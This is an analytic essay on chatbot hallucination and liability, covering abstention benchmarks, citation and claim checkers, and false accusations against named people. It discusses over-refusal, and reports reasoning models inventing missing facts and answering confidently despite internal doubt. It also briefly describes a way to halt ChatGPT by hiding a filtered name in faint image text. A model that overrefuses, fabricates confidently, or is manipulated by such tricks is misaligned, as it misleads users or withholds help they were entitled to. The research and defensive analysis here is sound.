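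According to Voss, Carbon answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so its low rate did not come from refusing nearly everything. The rate was the lowest among models that reached 45%, which means that at most 2 or 3 of every 100 questions got a false answer. Carbon's over-refusal, or how many of the declined questions it could have answered correctly, is unknown. A tester could find out by asking those questions again, telling the model to give its best guess, and counting the right answers. The number might be large, as it was in the simulation by Yona and colleagues.

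Kirichenko and colleagues checked whether models abstained unnecessarily. They measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and precision, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, so the models seldom abstained when they should have answered. But these models, from 2024 and early 2025, abstained too little, and a model trained to be much more cautious could easily abstain too often.

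### Questions that nobody could answer as asked

Even a model that knows a great deal sometimes needs to withhold an answer, because some questions leave out necessary information. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give their dog, which has been prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, so the model should ask for it.

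The benchmark AbstentionBench tests 20 models on 20 collections of questions. Some questions have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others lack essential information, and the researchers made many of these by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. An abstention could be a plain "I don't know", a request for clarification, or a partial answer that explained what was missing. A small language model classified the responses, and its classifications matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

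Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Abstention ranged from near-perfect on one set of famous unknowns to almost none on MediQ, a set of medical questions. The MediQ result should worry anyone deploying a medical chatbot, since patients often describe their symptoms incompletely.

Training models to reason made them worse at saying they do not know. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from, and abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning training had raised accuracy. The models often invented the missing information and then solved the resulting problem. Letting one of the models reason for longer improved its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

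The models seem to detect the gap, since their written reasoning often expressed doubt before they gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have some internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it by abstaining, and proposed a method to correct this. If models already have this information, training them to use it should be easier than teaching them something new.

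Later evidence suggests that the harm from reasoning depends on the model and how its developer trained it. Even in the original study, varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Fan and colleagues found on HalluHard that effective reasoning reduced hallucinations, though extra effort did not always help further. Argon has its 4% rate at its highest reasoning setting, but raising Carbon's effort from medium to high nearly tripled its wrong-guess rate. These tests measure different abilities, such as declining to recall an obscure fact and noticing that a dog's weight is missing. Still, a developer can no longer argue that a reasoning model is bound to guess.

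Abstention problems also affect everyday questions. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its chatbot benchmark. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, then marked the answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive topics, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

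When the chatbots were wrong, they often expressed no doubt. They presented outdated figures as current, and several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Twenty-two questions are too few for a reliable error rate, but the pattern is relevant to the tenant because rental law varies from city to city. A general chatbot without her location should ask for it before citing any code. Repeating the questions daily also showed that some answers changed from one day to the next, which a single round of testing would have missed.

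### Whether reasonable care requires it

Only a developer can train a model to say it does not know, so a deployer like the housing website is not careless for failing to do so. But the deployer can be careless in how it chooses or instructs the model.

Independent testers have measured the results of training but not how much any particular method contributes. A court could therefore reasonably find that a low rate of guessing is achievable, but it would have trouble finding that a developer should have used a specific method, such as a three-way reward. Training adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer, since the developer pays for it once and a refusal is usually shorter than an invented answer. A cautious model may rank lower on tests that count only right answers, and the developer could lose some sales as a result. A court would have little reason to give those lost sales much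 weight, because a lower rank doesn't make the product less useful to anyone.

Over-refusal is the serious drawback, and public figures don't show it. This makes it hard to specify how cautious a model has to be, but it does not excuse a developer that rewards only right answers and ignores the effect on guessing. OpenAI researchers helped publish the threshold argument in September 2025, and since then no large developer can plausibly say that it could not have foreseen the result. Industry practice doesn't settle the matter, because leading companies' rates run from 4% to 59%, a division similar to the one Hand found among the tugs.

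A careful developer should also tell deployers how the effort settings differ. For each setting, it could publish the percentage of questions the model answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines to answer, and estimate how many of the declined questions the model could have answered correctly. This requires only some extra testing.

The deployer can then apply the formula. Suppose the housing website's current model answers every question, with 85 right and 15 wrong out of 100. A more cautious model at the same price gets 73 right, gets 3 wrong, and declines 24. Switching would prevent $24 of harm from 12 wrong answers, at $2 each, and lose $12 of value from 12 right answers, at $1 each. Reasonable care would require the switch unless it cost more than $12 per 100 questions in other ways. If the cautious model got only 55 right, with the same 3 wrong, the website would lose $30 of useful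 answers to prevent $24 of harm, so it could keep its current model. The website can only do this calculation if it tests both models on its own questions, with its own documents.

Changing a model's instructions is cheaper than changing the model. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model, describing when the model should not give a definite answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, with no significant loss of precision. The researchers doubt that this solves the underlying problem, and newer models may respond differently. But any deployer can write and test a few sentences of instructions in an afternoon, at almost no cost. A company that gives advice on law, health or money would find it hard to justify never having tried this.

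The tenant would still have to prove causation, which she could do fairly directly for this safeguard. An expert could put her exact question to the more cautious model 100 times, with the website's documents and instructions. If the model declined or answered correctly 80 times, that would be much better evidence about her own loss than any leaderboard. The expert would need the version of the model that was available when she asked, and developers withdraw old versions, so her lawyer should arrange the test early.

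## Checking claims before the user sees them

Even the cautious model that the housing website considered would give three wrong answers in every 100. To catch them, the website has to check each answer before the tenant reads it. Whether that is feasible depends on the kind of check, although OpenAI's expert told the Georgia court that a developer could not feasibly monitor accuracy in real time. An exact lookup, which takes the least work, searches a database to see whether a cited case, paper, quotation, link or software package exists. A comparison tests each sentence against text the system has already retrieved. An open search, which takes the most work, looks for new evidence on every claim.

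### One answer, checked in full

Suppose the website runs an open search on the answer about repainting. The checker first splits the draft into three claims that can each be true or false on their own: the landlord may not deduct for repainting, Section 14 forbids it, and Hallam and Reyes (2019) found that tenants win nine times in ten. It then searches for each source. It finds the Rental Code at once, but several differently worded searches turn up no study by Hallam and Reyes. It then reads Section 14, which requires landlords to itemise deductions but doesn't mention repainting. It therefore marks both citations as failed.

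The system now has to delete, correct or flag the claims that failed the check. It can delete the sentence about the study and correct the one about Section 14. The opening "No" is harder because its only support was those two claims, and a system that edits one sentence at a time would leave it in. A better answer would be that Section 14 requires an itemised list, that the search found no rule on repainting, and that the tenant should ask the city's housing office before she sues. The model could make new mistakes while rewriting, so the new sentences need checking too.

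This procedure comes from research on measuring hallucinations. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, split long answers into single facts and scored the share that were correct. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, added Google searches. For each fact, a model searches up to five times, writing a new query each time, and then decides whether the results support the fact. But Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE uses only the snippets on the results page, so it may reject a true claim when the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one when a snippet is ambiguous.

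The automatic judge that Fan and colleagues built for HalluHard opens the sources, both web pages and PDFs. It searches up to five times per claim and stops when it has enough evidence. It then passes the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, to a model that decides separately whether the source is real and whether it supports the claim. To test the judge, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions.

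| Who agreed with whom | On whether the source is real | On whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two humans with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the humans' consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The judge appears better than a human at recognising real sources, but the comparison slightly favours the judge because the students had already resolved their disagreements when they produced the consensus. The sample of ten answers is also small. In a second test, a human reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions on legal claims and agreed with 94% on sources and 86% on content. Many of the mistakes came from strictness. The judge rejected one real article because the citation gave its last page as 644 instead of 645, and a real court decision because its searches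 could not confirm the page numbers.

The searches for the ten answers cost about $0.11, or 1.1 cents per answer of about 12 claims. At that rate, searches for a three-claim answer like the tenant's would cost a little over a quarter of a cent. GPT-5-mini, which did the judging, cost extra. In total, the judge cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model with web search and took roughly as long. The students' work took around ten hours.

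A deployer that copied this design would have to change one rule. Under the judge's instructions for legal claims, a claim counts as not hallucinated if its source page won't open. That may be fair when testing a model, but a user should be told that the claim couldn't be checked.

### Looking up whether a source exists

**Court cases.** In April 2024 the non-profit Free Law Project launched a standalone lookup service as a guardrail for people who use AI to write legal text. According to its *Citation Lookup API* (2024), the service finds the case citations in up to about fifty pages of text and matches them to court opinions. The current documentation, *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, lists coverage of 18.1 million citations and a limit of 60 a minute. The service does not look up statutes or law journals, so it could not have checked either of the tenant's sources.

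The lookup also has to compare names. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, describe a model that cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at volume 995, page 348 of a real series of law reports. The case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

**Papers.** Scholarly references are messier, because people abbreviate journals and drop subtitles. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, searched two large indexes, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and scored how closely each candidate record matched the citation:

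s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t, a, y and v measure the match in title, authors, year and venue, each from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.85 means the paper exists, a score below 0.60 means it is fabricated, and anything in between is unresolved. Suppose the closest record to Hallam and Reyes is a 2019 paper by other people, in another journal, with a title match of 0.7. The score is 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57, so the lookup classifies the citation as fabricated.

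But if the chatbot had attached the names Hallam and Reyes to a real title, year and journal, the score would be 0.80, which is unresolved. Such mixtures are common. The open models in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) were much worse at authors than at titles. When the larger one listed five references at a time, it got 45.8% of titles right but only 16.0% of author lists.

Zhao and colleagues checked 100 of their citation labels by hand. Of the 32 citations marked as existing, 31 existed, and of the 33 marked as fabricated, 29 were fabricated. Of the 35 marked as unresolved, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 remained doubtful. Between 36% and 61% of all citations were unresolved, depending on the model and the prompt. The models were older and had no search, so current products should leave fewer citations unresolved, but a company still needs a policy for them.

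*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* came with a free, 83-line tool that tries each cited link and, if the page is missing, looks for an old copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. When three models could call the tool while answering 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors, but nearly nine in ten of a sample of these were live or merely blocked. The smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged. A deployer should therefore have ordinary software remove dead links rather than rely on the model to do it.

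If the system has the source, a plain text search can confirm a quotation word for word. It can also catch errors that a much more elaborate check misses. Liu and colleagues altered one or two words in real quotations from court opinions, and a GPT-5 agent with legal search tools missed about one in six of the changes. A text search would catch all of them if it had the full opinion.

A product can also prevent misquotation by having software copy the passage from the source, so that the model cannot reword it. The programmer Simon Willison describes this pattern, called deterministic quoting. Anthropic's *Citations* feature does something similar and guarantees that each citation points to a real place in the documents the deployer supplied. Anthropic charges its standard rates for the feature and does not charge for generating the quoted text. The sentence beside the quotation can still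 overstate its meaning, but a tenant who saw the actual words of Section 14 would have had a good chance of noticing.

Programmers install ready-made packages from public registries. If a model invents a package name, an attacker can register that name and fill the package with malicious code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) examined nearly 200,000 coding answers from five recent models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names they mentioned did not exist. The study counted a name as missing only if two separate methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. An earlier version used old package lists and confused some packages' names with the different names programmers use for them in code. Correcting these errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

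Checking that a name exists is also a weaker safeguard for packages than for court cases. At least 23 of the names that Churilov's models suggested had once hosted malware. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, added a small classifier that examines features such as how many people maintain a package. Half of the names their system flagged were already in the registry, so a lookup alone would have passed them. Some of those may have been harmless packages with little information on record. A handwritten rule with two features worked as well as the classifier.

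### Comparing the draft with the retrieved text

A lookup would have passed the tenant's other bad citation, because Section 14 exists. To catch a content failure, the checker has to compare the sentence with the passage and decide whether the passage supports it. This task is narrow enough for a model trained only to do that. Oumi used its own claim-checking model this way to grade Google's AI Overviews.

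Comparing each claim with its retrieved passage costs little because the retrieval is already paid for. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists prices of $0.50 per million tokens read and $3 per million written for its reference-checking system. (Tokens are word fragments, and 1,500 English words make about 2,000 of them.) At those prices, checking 12 claims, each against its own 1,500-word passage, would cost 1.2 cents for reading and another 0.2 cents for writing 50-token verdicts. If all 12 claims rest on the same section of the Rental Code, the checker can read it once, and the total falls to about 0.3 cents.

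Two other detectors need no source at all. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures how much a model disagrees with itself. The system asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers all mean the same thing, H is 0. If seven tell the tenant "no" and three tell her "yes", it is 0.61. The model that gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday would score ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. A high score suggests that the model is guessing. A low score proves much less, because a model that has learned a falsehood will repeat it every time. Ten samples also cost about ten times as much as one answer, unless the system keeps them short.

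A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it writes and estimates whether the current statement is false. It adds very little computation, since the model produces those numbers anyway. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* traces errors in particular parts of a citation to specific neurons, which suggests that the model's internals contain signals a probe could detect. But only a company with access to those internals can use a probe, so the housing website, which rents its model, could not.

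Both detectors are better suited to choosing which answers need a proper check than to replacing that check, since neither can show the tenant what Section 14 requires. A plaintiff who wanted a court to require a detector would also need to have it tested on the defendant's own model and kind of question, because a threshold that works for trivia may not work for rental law.

### Why most alarms can be false

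Suppose a lookup flags 95% of invented citations and correctly passes 95% of real ones. Shi and colleagues report almost exactly these rates for their own tool on references from real manuscripts. The table shows the results for 10,000 citations.

| Share of citations that are invented | Invented ones caught | Real ones flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
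| 7% | 665 | 465 | 59% |
| 40% | 3,800 | 300 | 93% |

Chatbots' error rates span this whole range. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT models invented or misidentified between about 1% and 25% of the court cases they cited, with GPT-5.1 at 6.57%. On HalluHard's research questions, nearly 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims had a reference failure without search, compared with 7% with search. A checker that was clearly worthwhile for the model without search could therefore become a nuisance after the company adds search.

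İlter (2026) corrected his own study in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*. In January he reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. In November he checked the references again, using the papers' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs, and found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. None of the citations he had originally called phantoms was fabricated. Even the improved automatic check flagged 49 references, of which only five were fabricated. It wrongly flagged only about one in 200 real references, but there were so many real references that the false flags outnumbered the correct ones. It missed the other eight fabrications, mainly because they resembled real works. Two of the 13 carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted.

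Independent tests of finished tools are also discouraging. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker flagged 20 good ones but missed 15 bad ones. CheckIfExist (Abbonato, 2026), a free tool that searches three databases within seconds, caught 31 bad ones but flagged 34 good ones. Some of these errors came from reading references out of PDFs, which a chatbot checking its own draft doesn't have to do, but gaps in the databases would affect a chatbot just as much. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) reports that a commercial checker for lawyers caught cases the reviewer had invented but also rejected real ones that had only a Westlaw number or an abbreviated name.

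False alarms also add up within an answer. If each of 12 true claims has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A website that withheld every flagged answer would lose almost half of its correct 12-claim answers. In the housing example, the citation check stopped being worthwhile when it wrongly blocked 12% of answers. To stay under that limit with 12 claims per answer, the checker could wrongly flag only about 1% of true claims.

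So the system should rarely delete anything because of a single flag. It can run a second, more thorough check on flagged citations only. In the first row of the table, that means 590 citations out of 10,000, and the extra searches would cost about 54 cents at the prices Fan and colleagues paid. If the second check clears 90% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the real problems, about 90 correct flags and 50 false ones remain. The system can mark these citations with a note that it could not find the source, which does the user little harm if the source turns out to be real.

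### When the checker believes the same falsehood

That calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which is often untrue when both are language models. They learn from much the same text, so the checker may accept a false statement for the same reasons the writer produced it.

Raj and Sahu's results suggest how often related models fail on the same tasks. When a small Llama model kept producing suspicious package names, their system gave the task to a larger Llama model, which failed on about 84% of the same tasks. If a writer gets 10% of claims wrong, a checker that independently misses one error in ten leaves 1% of claims wrong, while a checker that shares 84% of the writer's errors leaves 8.4% wrong. The 84% may overstate the effect of using related models, because many of the prompts were traps that any model might have failed, and Raj and Sahu did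 not try a second model from another family.

Using another company's model as the checker is a limited safeguard, because it can make the same errors. Churilov tested five models from four companies and found 104 package names that all five invented. It is more reliable to give the checker evidence that no model wrote, such as the package registry, the court's opinion or the text of the code. The checker also has to use that evidence, and Shi and colleagues found that general-purpose models told to search did not reliably do so. Used as a checker, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of 3,586 real references in an artificial test set but 1,379 of 2,889 references from real manuscripts. A company should not rely on a vendor's score on clean data to predict how well a checker will work on the company's own answers.

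The web is also becoming a less independent check on what models write. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 hallucinated references in published papers on computing education, including 17 in one conference's 2026 proceedings, up from three the year before. Checkers that search the open web could find an invented study in a bibliography and treat that as proof that the study exists. Checkers should therefore require a record of the work from a publisher or an index, not just a mention of it.

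### Which checks reasonable care requires

**Exact lookup** is the first safeguard to qualify as reasonable care, at least where a nearly complete index exists. Several groups have measured it on court cases, papers, links and software packages. It costs little or nothing per citation, and a small deployer can add it without touching the model. Wrongly flagging correct citations is a manageable problem if a flag leads to a second look or a note instead of a deletion. The date matters, since the case lookup service opened almost a year after Frederick Riehl's conversation with ChatGPT, though it would not have helped him anyway because a newly filed complaint is not a court opinion. The current situation is close to the one in *The T.J. Hooper*: companies already sell citation checkers to lawyers, but general chatbots evidently did not all check their links, given that 3% to 13% of the links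 in one test were invented.

The argument for looking up cited sources is weaker where the index has gaps. A missing record is good evidence that a cited American appellate decision doesn't exist, but poor evidence that a city pamphlet doesn't. A company can therefore reasonably skip the lookup for sources that no database covers well, though it then has a stronger reason to keep its own copies of them.

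**Comparison with retrieved text** should count as reasonable care for a deployer that already has the text and whose users could lose money or their health. It costs about a cent per answer, and Anthropic sells part of it as a standard feature. The 86% to 88% agreement with humans is useful evidence, but it comes from difficult research and legal questions, and none of these studies measured how many injuries a comparison would prevent. A deployer can estimate the checker's accuracy on its own answers by having a person review a few hundred flagged and unflagged sentences. It is especially important to test whether the checker is too strict, because one that requires the source's exact wording will flag many fair paraphrases.

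**Open search on every claim** is usually more than reasonable care requires for ordinary questions. The searches themselves take few resources, but the model needs far more computation to read the results, and the user has to wait. The GPT-5 agent that Liu and colleagues tested took an average of 16.9 steps per excerpt from a legal brief. It caught 82.8% of the planted errors, but its overall score implies that about half of its flags were wrong. It found only 18.2% of wrong page references, partly because it lacked access to page numbers. The extra time matters much less for advice on drug doses or for a report that the user expects to take several minutes.

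The order in which a company adds the checks also affects the result. Suppose the housing website starts with 30 cents of expected harm per answer, and the checks have the following effects. The costs include delay and false alarms.

| Check, added in this order | Harm before it | Harm it prevents | Its cost | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact lookup | 30¢ | 9¢ | 1¢ | Yes |
| Comparison with retrieved text | 21¢ | 10¢ | 2¢ | Yes |
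| Open search | 11¢ | 2¢ | 4¢ | No |

If the average loss were $30,000 instead of $300, the open search would still cost 4 cents per answer but would prevent $2 of harm, so reasonable care would require it too.

A plaintiff has to choose carefully which missing check to base her claim on. If the tenant proves only that the website failed to look up Hallam and Reyes, its operator can reply that she would have sued anyway, because the answer also said that Section 14 supported her. She has a stronger case if she relies on the missing comparison, which would have removed the legal rule she was suing under.

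## Extra caution with statements about named people

The tenant chose to ask the housing website's chatbot a question and could have doubted the reply. A person whom a chatbot falsely accuses may never have used it. He did not see the warning under the text box, has no link to check, and may never find out why an employer stopped returning his calls.

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT about himself, it generated a false claim that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. noyb (2025), a digital rights group in Vienna, filed a complaint for him and points out that he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and that the age gap in the answer was close to the real one. A neighbour who recognised those details would have found the rest easier to believe.

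A model can also confuse one person with another, or a person with a subject they cover. ChatGPT portrayed a longtime trial journalist as a criminal, apparently by confusing him with the cases he covered, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Such mistakes predate chatbots. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reports that terrorist watch lists once confused a theatre historian named David Mayer with an ISIS member who sometimes used that name.

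Little has been published about most private people, so a search may find nothing to correct the model. Fan and colleagues cite *WildHallucinations*, a 2024 study that found that models hallucinate more about subjects without a Wikipedia page.

### How a model recognises a name

Part of the problem lies in how a model distinguishes familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Do I Know This Entity?* using sparse autoencoders, which separate the activity inside a model into many simpler signals. Some signals indicated that the model recognised an athlete or a film, and others indicated that it did not.

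The signals also affect the model's answers. By artificially strengthening them, Ferrando and colleagues could make the model refuse to answer questions about known subjects, or invent facts about unknown subjects that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The signals appear to act on later parts of the model that normally carry facts about a subject to where the answer begins.

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the finding: the model declines to answer by default, and signals for a known name switch that default off. Anthropic's researchers suspect that many hallucinations happen when the default is switched off by mistake, because the name is familiar but the model lacks the facts. The post also reports a test in Arabic in which Gemma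 2 2B placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, although the recognition signals worked as usual. A model that recognises a person's name may therefore still know nothing true about them.

HalluHard includes a small experiment that fits this explanation. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven groups. Four groups paired real but obscure artworks and research papers with invented ones, using the same question templates for both. One question asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another asked which gallery represents a work that does not exist. Models tended to decline questions about the invented items and to guess about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure real items appear in the training data just enough to prompt a guess, while invented ones don't appear at all. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 abstained more often,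 particularly on obscure items, but DeepSeek's models abstained less often.

The comparison of obscure and invented items covered only artworks and papers, so applying the result to people is an inference. If it does apply, the people most at risk are those whose names appear in a few local news stories or are shared with someone better known. A developer that tested its chatbot only with made-up names would then underestimate the risk.

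### Blocking a name after a complaint

In late 2024 users noticed that mentioning certain names in any context made ChatGPT produce an error message and end the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the names included those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. OpenAI's service for developers handled the same names normally, which suggests that the filter was outside the model. It also means that a company renting the model, like the housing website, did not get the filter's protection.

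The filter probably began with Hood, the Australian mayor whose threat to sue came up in the Georgia case. He had exposed corporate misconduct, but ChatGPT claimed he had gone to prison for bribery. OpenAI agreed to filter the claim within his 28-day deadline in April 2023. ChatGPT had also accused Turley of sexual harassment, citing a nonexistent *Washington Post* article.

The reasons for blocking the other names are less clear. Ars Technica concludes that the cause was probably complaints about false statements, but Techdirt calls this speculation. Zittrain had made no known complaint, and Scorza, an Italian data-protection expert, had written about using European law to have his data deleted. OpenAI told the *Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted that block. Mark Walters's name caused no error, although he was suing OpenAI at the time.

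A block on a name prevents the false accusation, but it also prevents ChatGPT from telling anyone that Hood was the whistleblower. It affects everyone who shares the name, too. A teacher with a pupil named David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The engineer Riley Goodside found that he could stop a conversation by hiding the name in faint letters in an image. A website could keep ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to it.

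### Blocking the claim instead

The law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a narrower remedy in *Large Libel Models?* (2023), arguing that a company may be acting with actual malice if it learns that its program is producing a particular false accusation and refuses to act. *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, an instalment of the article on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, explains how a company could comply.

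In Volokh's example, a chatbot has invented a federal prosecution of a man he calls R.R. and press quotations about him. R.R. reports this to the company. An employee searches the named publications, finds no such quotations, and adds the allegation to a table of statements the program should not produce. Separate software then compares each drafted answer with the table and removes any match. The company builds this software only once and does not have to retrain the model.

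The filter has to compare meanings rather than exact words, because the model might write "pleaded guilty to fraud" in one answer and "admitted swindling investors" in another. It will therefore miss some versions and block some harmless sentences. Volokh accepts these errors because the company would owe only reasonable steps, not perfection. He also thinks the company should have to prove that such a filter is impractical. A company whose model scores near the top tenth on the bar exam will struggle to argue that it cannot detect a certain name beside a claim of embezzlement. People could evade the filter with clever prompts, but they would then have good reason to distrust the answer.

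He makes an exception for real disputes. If a credible newspaper reported an accusation and the accused denies it, the company should not have to investigate who is right. Without this exception, anyone with an embarrassing past could have reports of it removed by complaining.

The legal argument relies on law developed for older media. A bookshop can be liable once it knows that a book is defamatory. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton*, the US Supreme Court allowed a finding of actual malice partly because nobody at a newspaper had listened to tapes that might have cleared the man it was accusing. Robby Starbuck's suit against Google depends on a similar argument, that the company ignored notices.

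The James Madison Institute's later paper, *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law*, proposes a stricter test for people who complain. The company would be liable only if the allegation had no traceable source, the user had not asked for it, and the notice identified the exact prompt and output. It is fair to require a specific allegation, because no employee can check a complaint as vague as "your chatbot lies about me". But it is unfair to require the exact prompt, because a man who hears about an accusation from a friend may never see the prompt, and the company can block the accusation without it.

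### Caution before anyone complains

Holmen could not have sent a notice before the first false answer. To prevent that answer, the system has to be careful in advance.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* suggests several precautions. An AI company could check that quotations exist or, if that is infeasible, stop its model from using quotation marks except in fiction and hypotheticals. In many of Volokh's informal tests, most of the quotations were wrong. The system could also recheck any answer that seems to accuse someone of misconduct. When Volokh asked GPT-4 for law professors with criminal convictions, it named a real professor and mentioned plagiarism allegations, but it withdrew the allegations when he asked for more detail.

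Having the model recheck its own answer is probably the weakest of these ideas. The model may repeat its original mistake, and one that retracts its answer whenever a user asks again may withdraw a true statement.

The following procedure is a synthesis of Volokh's suggestions and the checks described earlier, not an established standard:

1. Look for a statement in the draft that names a real person and would seriously damage that person's reputation, such as a claim of crime, fraud or abuse. Leave other statements to the ordinary checks.
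2. Find a source that makes the same claim. An arrest does not support a claim of conviction.
3. Compare the person in the source with the person in the question, using details such as age, town and occupation.
4. If both the claim and the person match, state the fact and link to the source. Otherwise, leave out the accusation but answer the rest of the question.

Suppose a landlord asks the housing website's chatbot whether a rental applicant, Edwin Tarrow, has a criminal record. The applicant is a 34-year-old nurse from Millbrook. A newspaper has reported the fraud conviction of another Edwin Tarrow, a 58-year-old contractor from Fairhaven. (Both men are fictional.) The coverage makes the name familiar, and that familiarity might switch off the model's caution and lead it to attribute the contractor's conviction to the nurse.

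| What the landlord tells the chatbot | What matches the newspaper report | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tarrow, 34, nurse, Millbrook | The name only | It found no report about this person |
| Tarrow, with no other details | The name only | It asks for more details and accuses nobody |
| Tarrow, 58, contractor, Fairhaven | Name, age, occupation and town | It reports the conviction, with the date and a link |

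The first reply does not mention the contractor, because a landlord who reads about a namesake's fraud may hold it against the nurse anyway.

How many details should match depends on how common the name is. Suppose n people share it, one of them has the conviction, and a fraction f of the others would match the known details by chance. If the person in the question matches those details, the probability that he is the one with the conviction is

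1 / (1 + (n − 1) × f)

If 20 people share a name and there is nothing else to match on, f is 1 and the probability is 5%. If each of the others has a 1 in 50 chance of sharing the birth year, a matching year raises the probability to 72%. If each also has a 1 in 50 chance of living in the same town, and town and age are unrelated, a match on both raises it to 99.2%.

If a false accusation would do $10,000 of harm and a true one is worth $100 to the landlord, the harm is 100 times the benefit. Under the rule for when to guess, the chatbot should then be at least 99.0% sure. A name and a birth year fall far short of that threshold. Adding the town just meets it, provided the newspaper was right.

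ChatGPT has already given an answer somewhat like the second row. After Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint, Neowin asked ChatGPT who he was. It mentioned people named Arve Holmen with businesses in Norway and said it did not know whether they were the same person (*ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*). One answer doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a general chatbot can keep namesakes apart without refusing to discuss them.

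### Objections to stricter rules for names

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh expects weak claims to follow the strong ones, and a company has to pay lawyers even when it wins. OpenAI can afford this more easily than a new competitor, which might not even find an insurer. Companies might therefore limit what their models output about real people, which would remove accurate information along with false accusations.

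He adds that a newspaper reporter can usually tell a public official from a private person, who may have to prove only negligence. A program cannot do this reliably, so it might say too little about officials in order to avoid defaming private people. The graded procedure reduces this problem because it requires a source for statements about either. The chatbot can report a senator's conviction, which will be in court records and newspapers. It cannot repeat a rumour about the senator, though a user can still ask what a particular newspaper alleged.

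Another objection is that users should treat an answer as a starting point for research. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* calls this perhaps the strongest argument for immunity, and Techdirt argues that responsibility should lie with whoever relies on or publishes an unchecked answer. But the landlord who rejects the nurse publishes nothing, and the nurse cannot make him check. Volokh also rejects the immunity, partly because many users will not be that careful.

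Section 230, an American statute, shields websites from liability for what other people post. Volokh argues that it usually will not protect an AI company when its chatbot accuses someone, because the company's own program wrote the accusation. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024) is more cautious and concludes that both immunity and liability depend closely on the technical details of the system. A company has a better claim to immunity when its chatbot copies a sentence from a web page than when the chatbot invents a conviction.

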